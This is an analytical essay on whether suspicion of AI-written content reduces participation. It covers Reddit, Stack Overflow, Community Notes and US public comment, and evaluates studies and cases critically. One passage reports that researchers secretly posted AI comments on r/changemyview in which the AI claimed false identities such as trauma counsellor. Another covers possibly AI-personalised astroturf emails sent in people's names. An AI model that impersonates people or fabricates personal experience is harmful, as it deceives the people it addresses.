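Some moderators are still concerned. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026) describes keeping communities human as a job "as grueling as it is fraught." Gilbert studies online communities and moderates r/AskHistorians, so this is informed testimony, but Gilbert is also arguing that moderators need more support.

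Seven of the 15 moderators believed that AI content had decreased after their communities introduced rules. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) found a similar pattern on Stack Exchange, the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow. After the bans, a detector flagged a smaller share of answers in communities with a ban than in those without one, but it still flagged some in both.

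### What Reddit's rules reveal

*AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of these rules, compared 227,737 English-language subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. The share with a rule about AI rose from 0.6% to 1.2% overall, and from 8.4% to 17.1% among the largest 1% of subreddits. The moderator study had put the share among the largest 1% at 20% in 2023, but that figure came from a rougher keyword search, so it is a poor baseline for measuring growth.

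In May 2026, a University of Washington student project, r/under_the_algorithm's *Does Your Sub-reddit Allow AI-Generated Content?* (2026), found AI rules in 706 of 4,335 subreddits with more than 100,000 members, or 16%. This does not show that rules have stopped spreading, because the project covered nearly twice as many subreddits as the earlier study's largest 1% and so probably included smaller ones, where rules are less common. A language model classified the rules, and the students checked only a tenth of its classifications by hand.

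Few of the rules express suspicion of other members. In the 2024 data, 13% of AI rules cited low quality as a reason, 12% cited inauthenticity, 11% cited low effort, and fewer than 1% cited the fact that AI content was not human. Many of the inauthenticity rules concerned doctored photographs of celebrities.

A community can also have strong views on AI without writing a rule about it. Subreddits for social support were less likely than others to have one. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that rules tend to appear where members have disagreed, so a support group whose members already agree may not need one. This would fit the *PeerPen* researchers' experience in mental health forums, where several people criticised the idea of using AI to write supportive replies.

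Some rules restrict accusations instead. According to *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), r/aiArt, a forum for AI-generated art, bans members from questioning whether an image was made with AI. On a forum for human work, such a rule could protect people from false accusations. It would also make suspicion harder to measure from public posts, because members would not post their doubts.

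### The people who have already left

Surveys of current members miss those who have already left, who matter most for the claim that suspicion causes withdrawal. Suppose 100 of a forum's 1,000 members leave because they suspect bots, and another 50 stay but post less for the same reason. Suspicion has affected 15% of the original members, but a survey of every remaining member would find only 50 out of 900, or 5.6%.

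This problem affected the search for interviewees in the knowledge-community survey. Some people declined because they were no longer active in online communities. One moderator first expressed interest, then withdrew, explaining by email that he had decided to leave his community. He was apparently the moderator who also wrote to the researchers that "AI is contaminating" Reddit. This is the clearest case of someone leaving in any of these studies, and it came up only because he refused an interview. His words suggest that he disliked AI on the site, but they don't show whether he doubted particular members or was tired of sorting posts.

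The moderator interviews probably overstate concern across Reddit, because Lloyd and colleagues deliberately chose communities that restricted AI. Some of the strongest critics of AI refused to take part in the *PeerPen* study, so its results probably understate opposition.

Small samples can also miss less common views. If 10% of volunteers had considered quitting over suspected bots, a random sample of 15 would include none of them about a fifth of the time.

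### How questions shape the answers

Survey questions about AI can create some of the concern they measure. In Zhu and Molnar's email experiment, mentioning that a chatbot might have written a message lowered readers' opinion of the sender. A survey with dozens of questions about AI is likely to have a similar effect. Asking people to compare their activity before and after AI also encourages them to attribute any change to AI.

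Another weakness of agree-or-disagree questions is that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Respondents in the knowledge-community survey did not agree with everything, though, since most rejected the statement that AI had no impact on originality.

Lloyd and colleagues asked moderators what concerns they had about AI, which presumes that they had some. But they also asked how these concerns compared with others, which gave moderators a chance to say that AI mattered less. One moderator from r/CryptoCurrency said that AI would have been a top concern in early 2023 but that things had since "calmed down quite a bit."

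A poll of a random sample of the whole population could reach people who have left these sites. Pollsters would need to ask about behaviour as well as belief. They could first ask whether respondents had ever contributed to a forum and whether they now did so more or less than a year ago. They could then ask respondents to explain any change in their own words, and only then mention AI. To measure how much the order of the questions affects the answers, they could ask a random half of respondents about bots first.

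Such a poll would have to be large. In a sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error for a share near 50% is about three percentage points. If only 100 of them had once contributed to a forum and stopped, the margin for the share citing a particular reason would be about ten points.

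## Activity records from forums and Community Notes

Activity records capture departures that surveys miss, but a drop in activity looks the same whether members left out of suspicion, boredom or a preference for ChatGPT. The records are therefore evidence of suspicion only to the extent that they can rule out the other causes.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

The best-known decline in activity since ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 is on Stack Overflow. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT had reduced weekly posts there by 16%. Their estimate was 25% in the version published in 2024, according to *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026).

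Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used difference-in-differences, comparing the change on Stack Overflow with the change over the same period on sites where ChatGPT should have mattered less. These sites were Stack Overflow's Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then much worse at mathematics. Suppose, for illustration, that posts fell by 20% on Stack Overflow and by 5% on the other sites. Stack Overflow would then have kept 80% of its posts instead of the 95% expected without ChatGPT. Since 0.80 / 0.95 is about 0.84, the estimated effect is a fall of about 16%. This assumes that without ChatGPT, posts on all the sites would have changed in the same proportion.

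The method removes the effect of anything that affected all the sites equally, such as holidays, but not of events specific to Stack Overflow. The site announced a ban on ChatGPT answers on 5 December 2022 (*Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, 2026), so the estimated fall may include posts that moderators deleted under the ban.

The comparison also cannot separate the effects of substitution and suspicion, because the Russian and Chinese sites probably had less of both. People with easy access to ChatGPT could take their questions to it, and they could also paste its answers into Stack Overflow and make other members suspicious.

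Other evidence points towards substitution. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT replaced Stack Overflow more readily for programming languages on which it had more training data. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites research by Quinn and Gutt on a knowledge-sharing site where engagement fell after ChatGPT's release and the remaining questions became more complex. That would happen if people took their easy questions to a chatbot. The increase in complexity also counts against Akerlof's mechanism, in which the most careful contributors leave early, but suspicion could still explain it if casual members gave up first.

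Later estimates for Stack Overflow vary widely. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a 2026 study by Xue and colleagues that found an average decline of 14%, rising to as much as 27.9% over time. An earlier version of the same study reported 2.6%. If people are substituting chatbots for the forum, the decline should grow as more people adopt them, but growing suspicion would produce the same curve.

### Advice forums on Reddit

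If chatbots were replacing online advice in general, Reddit's advice forums should have shrunk too. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 informational communities, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting, where a chatbot is a poor replacement. They also studied 29 support communities, where people want a reply from another person, and six "curiosity" communities, such as r/explainlikeimfive. They compared the period from December 2022 through May 2023 with the same months a year earlier.

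They then repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Any "effect" at those dates must come from something other than ChatGPT, such as one kind of community slowly gaining on another. The table shows their results converted to percentages. All changes are relative to the hobby communities.

| Type of community | Change in posts after ChatGPT | Average change at earlier dates | Range at earlier dates |
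|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | +5.1% | −0.4% | −12% to +10% |
| Support | −1.8% | +11% | −17% to +27% |
| Curiosity | −18.3% | −18% | −25% to −10% |

The 95% confidence interval for informational communities excludes any fall larger than 3.4%. Some of the rise could be drift, but even if these communities had been gaining at the fastest rate seen at any earlier date, the underlying fall would be only about 4%.

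Posts in the curiosity communities fell by 18.3% (p = 0.002), but they had already been falling at about the same rate for at least five years. A simple comparison could therefore mislead readers into blaming ChatGPT for the decline.

The support communities are the most relevant to suspicion, because a reply there is worth less if it might not have come from a person. They had typically grown 11% a year relative to the hobby communities, and this relative growth stopped after ChatGPT's release. However, it had varied so much from year to year that a year without any was not unusual.

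AI-written posts could have hidden a decline in human-written ones. To test this, Ibrahim and Zaki ran a detector on 274,411 posts from 2021–22 and 2024–25. They estimated that the share of AI-written posts rose two to three percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby ones. If that gap were at least 5.1 points, they could not rule out an 8.3% fall in human-written posts, the smallest decline that earlier research had reported for Reddit. For some language models, the upper end of the estimated gap exceeds 5.1 points, so a hidden fall of that size is unlikely but possible.

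This is good evidence against large-scale substitution in the first six months, but much weaker evidence that suspicion didn't reduce participation. If people all over Reddit had begun to suspect bots and posted less, the hobby communities would have shrunk too, and the comparison would not have shown the decline.

Participation can also rise for reasons unrelated to trust. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) found that when Google began showing AI summaries above its search results, daily comments rose by 12.0% in the Reddit communities those summaries drew on, relative to adult-content communities. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4%, so the growth came mainly from additional commenters. An influx like this could easily hide the departure of a few members who suspected AI-generated input.

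### Declared bots on Reddit

Older records from Reddit rule out substitution by chatbots as an explanation because they predate ChatGPT. Safadi, Lalor and Berente studied communities where bot activity grew between 2005 and 2019. *More chatter and less connection*, the Terry College of Business' summary of their 2024 paper, reports that people interacted with a wider range of other users but had fewer back-and-forth discussions as bots that post content became more active. Lalor attributes this to bots now being more likely to reply to a post or interrupt a conversation between two people. Where bots enforced the rules, human moderators became less central.

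These results concern the depth of conversation more than the number of people taking part. Reeves and Simperl (2025), in *Machines in the Margins*, add that the bots reduced users' attachment to individual communities, which might eventually lead some to leave. But many of the bots were open about being bots, such as WikiTextBot, which replied to Wikipedia links with a summary of the article. The study is therefore better evidence of how people react to known machines than of the effects of suspicion. Communities that attract bots may also be growing, and growth alone could make conversations shallower.

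*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by assigning bots at random. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave small awards to Reddit users from an account that looked human or from one that announced "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message praised the user's logic, empathy or integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. The experiment had 2,442 cases, including a group that received nothing.

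Users who won the bot's lottery wrote fewer posts and comments over the next 12 hours than users who received nothing (p = 0.027), and fewer words in total (p = 0.009). The bot's other awards did not significantly reduce activity. A lottery prize may have discouraged people because they took it as a sign that nobody had read what they wrote. Oda and colleagues did not adjust these p-values for the number of comparisons. They compared eight kinds of award with no award, so a simple correction would require a p-value below about 0.006, and both results are above that.

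### Artists and accusations

Suspicion itself is visible in the records of Reddit's art forums. For *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits*, Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024) searched 57 of these forums for posts whose authors admitted using AI and for comments accusing a poster of using it. In 2022 and 2023, such posts made up only 0.49% of all image posts.

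Admissions peaked in August 2022 and then declined. Accusations rose at about that time, stayed high for longer, and became more hostile. The share of accusing comments that were negative rose from 28% in early 2023 to 51% by the end of the year in communities with no rule about AI, but only from 39% to 42% in communities that banned it.

Accused posts also tended to be popular. A popular post has more viewers, and it takes only one of them to make an accusation, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence that readers suspect work they dislike.

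The number of image posts began falling in August 2021, before the image generators DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion became widely available in 2022. Suspicion of AI therefore cannot have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. Matatov and colleagues did not check whether accused artists posted less afterwards.

They did follow newcomers. In communities that banned AI, 8.6% of newcomers whose first image was openly AI-generated posted again after at least a month, compared with 23.5% of newcomers overall. In communities with no rule on AI, the figures were 17.8% and 18.7%. The gap in communities with bans is probably due more to the bans themselves than to suspicion, since these newcomers had admitted using AI where it was not allowed.

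A study of Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, by Wei and Tyson found some evidence that fewer human artists joined after AI art arrived, but later papers describe the result differently. Reeves and Simperl say that new user registrations fell. Matatov and colleagues say that the number of new creators rose overall, although the number of new creators of human-made work fell by 4.3%. The second account is more specific, and the two would agree if Reeves and Simperl meant registrations by artists who work without AI.

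Pixiv requires artists to label AI work, so suspicion is not the obvious explanation for that 4.3%. Some of the missing newcomers may have joined as AI artists instead, and others may have had less to gain from joining. Matatov and colleagues say that new artworks increased by 50% without a corresponding increase in views or comments. If total views stayed flat, the average new work received about a third fewer views.

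### AI writing and engagement on LinkedIn

*AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that readers don't avoid AI-assisted writing. The researchers used a detector to score 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited them, then compared posts by the same author. A post that scored 0.1 higher than the author's other posts received about 1.5% more reactions and 1.9% more comments.

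Post length and a few other features, such as fewer links and more requests for comments, statistically accounted for 92% of the association with total engagement. Readers may therefore have been responding to longer posts, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote them.

Wu and colleagues also compared the first and second halves of each author's posting history. Authors whose AI scores rose by at least 0.1 posted 10.7% more often in the second half, while those whose scores barely changed posted 5.7% less often. Authors whose scores fell by at least 0.1 also posted 4.5% more often, so rising AI scores alone don't explain the pattern.

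These findings count against the idea that AI-assisted text drives readers away as soon as it appears. They are weaker evidence about suspicion, because the posts did not disclose AI use and many readers may not have noticed it. A comment accusing the author of using AI would also count as engagement. The analysis of posting histories covered only authors with at least four posts and at least one in each half of their history, so it excludes anyone who gave up early. LinkedIn users may also put up with writing they distrust because they need the site for work.

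### The disclosure on r/changemyview

The closest thing to a natural experiment on suspicion took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit debating forum. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments there between November 2024 and March 2025. The paper's dataset contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or experience, such as being a trauma counsellor. The researchers told the moderators on 17 March, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the public on 26 April.

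In this case, the effects of suspicion are unusually easy to separate from those of congestion. The AI accounts had posted only about a dozen comments a day, too few to overwhelm anyone, and had stopped at least 40 days before members found out. If posting fell after 26 April, extra work from these accounts could not have caused it. The day after the disclosure, the blog post *Unauthorised AI Bots on Reddit are Eroding Sociality* predicted that people would keep moving to group chats and to forums that are harder for bots to enter.

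No published study appears to have compared posting on r/changemyview before and after the disclosure. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed what the AI accounts wrote, not what members did later.

Reddit archives would make the comparison possible, but a simple count could be misleading. News coverage probably brought in curious visitors, and an angry discussion produces many comments even if some participants are about to leave. Forum activity also fluctuates a lot. In Ibrahim and Zaki's data, the year-to-year change in a single community had a standard deviation of about 0.19 on a logarithmic scale, so posting on r/changemyview would have to fall by about a third to stand out from ordinary variation. A comparison over a few weeks would detect smaller changes, because communities drift less in that time.

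Researchers could learn more by following individual members, comparing those who received a reply from one of the AI accounts with similar members who started threads in the same weeks but received none. Both groups saw the same news, but only the first had unknowingly argued with an AI. The comparison would miss any general loss of trust that affected both groups equally.

### How a Community Note wins agreement

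Community Notes uses a statistical model of its raters to find agreement between opposing sides. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the formula that predicts how user u will rate note n:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. f_u places the rater on a spectrum of opinion, and f_n measures how much the note appeals to one end of it. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint, and is the helpfulness score to which the 0.4 cut-off applies.

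In a simplified example, "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, left-wing raters are at +1 and right-wing raters at −1, and μ and i_u add up to 0.3 for everyone. If every left-wing rater approves of a note and every right-wing rater rejects it, the formula fits when f_n is 0.5 and i_n is 0.2, so X does not publish the note. If all raters approve, f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.7, so X publishes it. If only left-wing raters respond, the formula alone does not show whether they approve because the note is good or because it suits their side.

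### Authors were leaving before AI writers arrived

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues measured how many new authors were still writing notes a year after their first one.

| First note written in | Still writing a year later | Period of the later check |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 46% | First half of 2024 |
| Second half of 2023 | 40% | Second half of 2024 |
| First half of 2024 | 34% | First half of 2025 |
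| Second half of 2024 | 31% | Second half of 2025 |

X admitted the first official AI note writer on 2 September 2025, after most of this decline had happened. Contributors may already have suspected one another of using chatbots, but the data are anonymous and don't include their reasons for leaving.

Other causes are possible. X opened the programme to many more countries in 2023 and 2024, and later recruits may have been less committed than the early enthusiasts. The share of notes that reach helpful status has also been falling since May 2024, so new authors were less likely to see their notes published. Some people may also have used Grok instead of Community Notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite Zhou and Hou (2026), who found that engagement with Community Notes fell when X introduced Grok.

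In May 2025, an accident briefly left no notes visible on X, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. This fits the idea that people contribute less when they expect to have no influence, though some may have thought the system was broken. Those who carried on either had other motives or had not noticed.

New recruits have so far replaced the authors who left. The number of people writing at least one note a month settled at around 40,000 in the second half of 2024. But recruitment may be slowing. The total number of people who had ever written or rated a note grew from 930,000 in December 2024 to 1,280,000 a year later, a gain of about 29,000 a month. By June 2026 it had reached 1,408,000, a gain of about 21,000 a month. The slowdown coincides with the growth of AI note writing, but it could also mean that most people who wanted to join had already done so.

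### What happened after AI writers joined

Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes reaching helpful status each day was 86.0% higher in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer joined. They are SpaceXAI employees and built the Community Writer, so they have an interest in the programme's success. However, the notes, ratings and code are public, so others can check much of what they report.

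The 86.0% increase includes both human and AI notes, so it does not show whether people kept writing. Miller and colleagues call AI writing "additive" but give no figures for human notes over time. For every 100 helpful notes a day before AI writers, there were 186 a year later. If the Community Writer's share was still 52%, as it was in June 2026, all other writers together produced roughly 89. Some of those came from other AI writers, so the number of helpful notes by people probably fell by at least 11%. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues likewise describe human contributions to published notes as "far below the historical peaks".

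AI writers did not necessarily cause that fall, because author retention and publication rates were already declining. They may have contributed by proposing notes before others did. On posts where the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. Testing whether this discourages people would require comparing topics over time, but Miller and colleagues compare human and AI notes by topic only for June 2026.

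It is even less clear whether people kept rating notes as much as before. In 2025, Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, warned that human writers might lose motivation and that a flood of AI notes might overload raters. The Community Writer addresses the second risk by deleting notes that early ratings suggest will fail. In June 2026 it supplied 41% of proposed notes, but its notes received only 22% of all ratings. Miller and colleagues suggest that raters find it satisfying when a note they rated gets published, which might keep them involved. But they do not report whether the number of raters or ratings changed after AI writers joined.

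Official AI notes are labelled, so if they led people to rate less, the cause would probably be dislike of known AI, a heavier workload or a feeling that the programme no longer needs people, rather than suspicion. Researchers could use X's public data to count active human raters on each side of the opinion spectrum for every month, starting before September 2025.

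## Case reports from public comment

Researchers can track individual Community Notes contributors from month to month, but they can rarely track people who comment on US regulations. Federal law does not require commenters to identify themselves or agencies to verify their identities, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Rulemaking* (2019). The evidence on public comment is therefore mostly individual cases and raw counts.

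### Why agencies weigh reasons

Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to handle public comments as federal officials, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law does not require agencies to consider the number of comments on a proposed federal rule and puts more weight on the arguments in them. Because people choose whether to comment, even an honest count is a poor guide to what the wider public thinks.

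Form letters seem to have little effect on federal rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019) describes a study of about 1,000 form-letter campaigns aimed at 21 Environmental Protection Agency proposals. It reports that agencies reviewed the campaigns in detail but made no substantive changes to the final rules in response.

The best-known case of mass fake comments predates modern language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 20 million comments on whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. Marcum and Paine attribute most of these comments to a bot-farm scheme. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, gives a much lower figure, saying that bots used false identities to submit more than a million comments in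 favour of repeal. Regulators noticed the bot comments because hundreds of thousands used almost the same wording.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The most widely discussed recent case concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff proposed two rules to encourage manufacturers to sell electric furnaces and water heaters instead of gas ones. Electric models were to make up 30% of sales in 2027 and 90% in 2036, and manufacturers would have paid a fee on gas models. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

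The board usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. On 6 June 2025, it rejected the rules by seven votes to five. In February 2026, a Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform." Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company.

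Klink had already described the campaign in a sponsored interview, Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, saying he had needed "real emails from real voters" in the board members' constituencies. Many of the members hold elected office in the region, so they have more reason than federal staff to care how many voters object. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people. A response rate of about 4% would have produced 20,000 emails, so the volume alone does not prove that anyone misused people's names.

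District staff had other reasons for suspicion. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders (about 175 according to a later account in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*). Of the five who replied, two said they had sent the emails and three knew nothing about them.

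Unless those three had forgotten, somebody sent emails in their names without their knowledge. But five replies are too few to show how often this happened. Even if the five were a random sample of all the named senders, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would deny writing would run from 15% to 95%. They probably weren't, because people who had never heard of the rules might have been more likely to reply, out of alarm, or less likely, because they deleted the district's message as spam. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

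Nobody has established whether AI wrote the emails either. CiviClick did not respond to the newspaper's questions before the investigation appeared. Clevinger later denied using AI in this campaign, though he confirmed the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. He had boasted in the sponsored interview that CiviClick, unlike most platforms, produced "personalized 1-to-1 messages" instead of form letters. Either AI or a set of human-written templates could have produced such messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was highly sceptical of Clevinger's denial.

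It is also unclear who paid. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about funding.

The effect on the vote is uncertain too. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said that CiviClick's work had made "the ultimate difference," but he and Clevinger had a commercial interest in claiming credit. A federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue if the board passed the rules, and according to LAist, some members gave this as a reason for voting no. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that members were also worried about costs and the electricity grid. In Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025),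 members of the air board who welcomed the result credited the more than 250 people who "spoke out" against the rules, but about 250 people joined the meeting, and some supported the rules.

In March 2026, 22 state and local elected officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). No formal investigation had begun when Takemura's article appeared that month.

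Later accounts often left out these uncertainties. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) stated as fact that the district had received at least 20,000 AI-generated comments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI and public comment, quotes a letter in which associations of local governments claim that "many" of the supposed senders told district staff they were unaware of the emails, when only three people had done so. Readers of these accounts would have reason to suspect AI in the next consultation, even if AI had written none of the comments in this one.

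### Stolen names and AI-written text

Two similar cases support the finding that campaigns sometimes use people's names without their knowledge. Takemura cites a San Francisco Chronicle report in which ten people named as opponents of Bay Area air-quality rules said they had never sent the emails. The firm behind that campaign, Speak4, advertises its AI tools. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders did not know what the commissioners were referring to. CiviClick was involved in that campaign. As in the South Coast case, it is unclear whether AI wrote any of these messages.

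Whether AI wrote a comment and whether the named person agreed to send it are separate questions. An AI detector would miss a human-written form letter sent in someone's name without their consent, and it might flag a letter that a chatbot drafted for a resident who then read and approved it.

For *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, ran all 144 comments from two recent FCC proceedings through the AI-text detector Pangram. One proceeding was about moving telephone networks to internet technology and the other about satellite licensing. Pangram classified 131 comments (91%) as fully human-written and two as fully AI-generated. The other 11 showed some signs of AI. In one of these, from the satellite company Embratel, the opening sections looked human-written, while later sections on matters such as reporting requirements looked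 partly AI-generated. The institute suggests that lawyers wrote the core of the filing and used AI to help draft the more routine parts.

Most of these comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations with specific legal points to make. Somebody trying to simulate public outrage would be more likely to target a controversial proposal that attracts comments from the general public. The institute says so itself, and warns that detectors make mistakes. Its result is good evidence that AI had not taken over routine technical proceedings, but it cannot rule out floods elsewhere. (The post reporting it was itself written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as its opening line discloses.)

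### The comment count that anyone could inflate

Much of the alarm about floods of comments relies on the number displayed on Regulations.gov, the website most federal agencies use. In the summer of 2026, the New York Times and other outlets reported 500,000 comments on a proposal from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to change federal grant rules. Marcum and Haddad's *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026) showed that this number was unreliable.

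When commenters attached a file, the website asked whether it contained comments from more than one person or organisation and, if so, how many. They could enter any number up to 999,999, and the website added that number to the comment total for the docket (the public file on a proposal). Marcum and Haddad tested this on a proposal about managing public land, which had received 310 comments by the morning of 16 July. They submitted one comment and entered 999,999, and the next day the website showed more than a million comments.

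OMB had posted just over 50,000 comments on the grants proposal when Marcum and Haddad analysed it. They argued that the true total was probably closer to that number than to 500,000. They were right, but the number posted later grew to 164,654, so participation was about three times as high as the earlier count had suggested.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the website, removed the question on 4 September 2026, but Marcum and Haddad didn't notice at the time. In October, they saw that the gap between comments received and comments posted was staying fairly steady on a controversial census proposal, although they had expected campaigners to exploit the loophole there. They then compared copies of the website's code that the Internet Archive had saved over several months, as they explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (2026). The question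 was in a copy saved at 12:15 pm on 4 September and missing from one saved three hours later. On 10 September, the GSA also changed the description of the count to make clear that it included unpublished comments.

The GSA did not correct the old totals. The table shows four dockets as they stood in October 2026.

| Proposal | Received | Posted | Probable reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB, federal grants | 496,606 | 164,654 | Numbers entered in the form |
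| Bureau of Land Management, public land | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Mostly the 999,999 from the test |
| Federal Aviation Administration, maintenance of one aircraft model | 656,575 | 4 | Unproven, but Marcum and Haddad can think of no cause except the form |
| EPA, protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | The EPA posts one copy of a form letter to represent thousands |

Such large gaps are unusual. Marcum and Haddad checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules, and the two numbers were close for most of them.

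The count could be inflated without AI or fake comments. This may not always have involved dishonesty either, since organisations could use the form to submit many supporters' letters in one file. But someone who saw that 500,000 comments had been received and only 50,000 posted might well have suspected bots or a cover-up.

### Did people stop commenting?

Marcum and Paine count an average of 46,000 comments a year posted on Regulations.gov from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. Agencies did not open enough new dockets to explain the growth. The net neutrality comments did not contribute to it, because the FCC collects comments on its own website.

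These averages are evidence against the idea that the net neutrality scandal caused a general withdrawal from public comment. They are weaker evidence about AI, because most of the years from 2016 to 2025 came before ChatGPT, and an average over the whole decade might not show a fall in its last three years.

The large dockets of 2026 are better evidence. The comment period on the grants proposal ended in July 2026, five months after the Los Angeles Times investigation, and OMB posted more than 164,000 comments. Marcum and Paine report that the census proposal also drew more than 100,000 comments. Earlier versions of both rules had attracted few. Responses on this scale would be hard to explain if suspicion of AI simply drove people away from public comment.

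However, both proposals gave people unusually strong reasons to take part. According to Marcum and Paine, the grants proposal would put political priorities ahead of scientific peer review in research funding, and the census proposal would exclude undocumented immigrants from the count used to allocate seats in Congress. In the voting formula, B was high for many people. Suspicion might matter more for a routine proposal that people had little reason to comment on.

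Totals cannot show what would have happened without suspicion. If 200,000 people would otherwise have commented on the grants proposal and suspicion deterred 35,000 of them, the total would still have been about 165,000. A few huge dockets can also hide a decline everywhere else. Suppose 1,000 routine proposals each received three comments instead of six. Comments on them would have halved, but the 3,000 lost comments would equal less than 2% of those on the grants proposal.

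An older comparison shows how misleading averages can be. FiscalNote, a company that sells policy data, found that the average number of comments per docket rose from 253 in the last years of the Obama administration to 2,605 early in the first Trump administration, but the median was three in both periods. A few huge dockets produced the increase, including the net neutrality docket, which had many fake comments. An unknown share of the comments on the grants and census proposals may also not have come from the people named, because nobody had to verify who sent them.

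Changes in how agencies and campaigners handle comments can also affect the number posted. If more agencies copied the EPA and posted a single example of each form letter, that number would fall even if just as many people wrote. The GSA's website change could have the opposite effect. A researcher who replied to Marcum and Haddad's July post warned that organisations unable to report their supporters' letters as a group would tell each supporter to submit one separately. That would raise the number of posted comments, but it would also make it harder to take part and create more work for officials, a form of congestion.

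To see whether people are withdrawing from public comment, researchers could count distinct comments on routine proposals, excluding those from campaigns. They could also check whether people who gave their names in earlier years still comment.

The South Coast district could eventually provide a local test, because its board sent the rules back to a committee instead of abandoning them. But the district is considering identity checks for commenters, and if comments drop after the checks begin, the extra trouble might be the reason. Plummer, a campaigner, predicts that such safeguards will discourage people from taking part, but he offers no evidence that this has already happened.

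### When officials stop believing comments

Suspicion can also weaken public comment even if people keep commenting. If officials believe that many comments are fake, they may give less weight to the real ones. The Brennan Center notes that people who get no response from officials can become more disengaged from politics, so commenters may eventually stop commenting too.

A 2020 field experiment shows that officials already had trouble identifying AI-written messages. Kreps and Kriner sent about 35,000 emails on political issues to more than 7,000 state legislators. Humans wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. According to the Brennan Center's summary, legislators replied to both kinds equally often on three issues. On the other three, they replied to the AI-written emails 2% less often on average.

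Legislators in 2020 had little reason to expect AI-written emails, so the experiment does not measure how officials behave once they are suspicious. It does suggest that the legislators could not selectively discount AI-written messages. Officials who now want to guard against such messages but cannot reliably identify them may have to trust all messages less, including genuine ones. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment and first warning a random half of the legislators about AI-written mail.

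Some officials do express doubt. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, asked in Planning Magazine, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?" He argued that the effort of commenting used to show that people cared, but AI can reduce that effort to zero. This resembles the buyers' problem in Akerlof's used-car market. But his remark does not show that he or anyone else has ignored a genuine comment.

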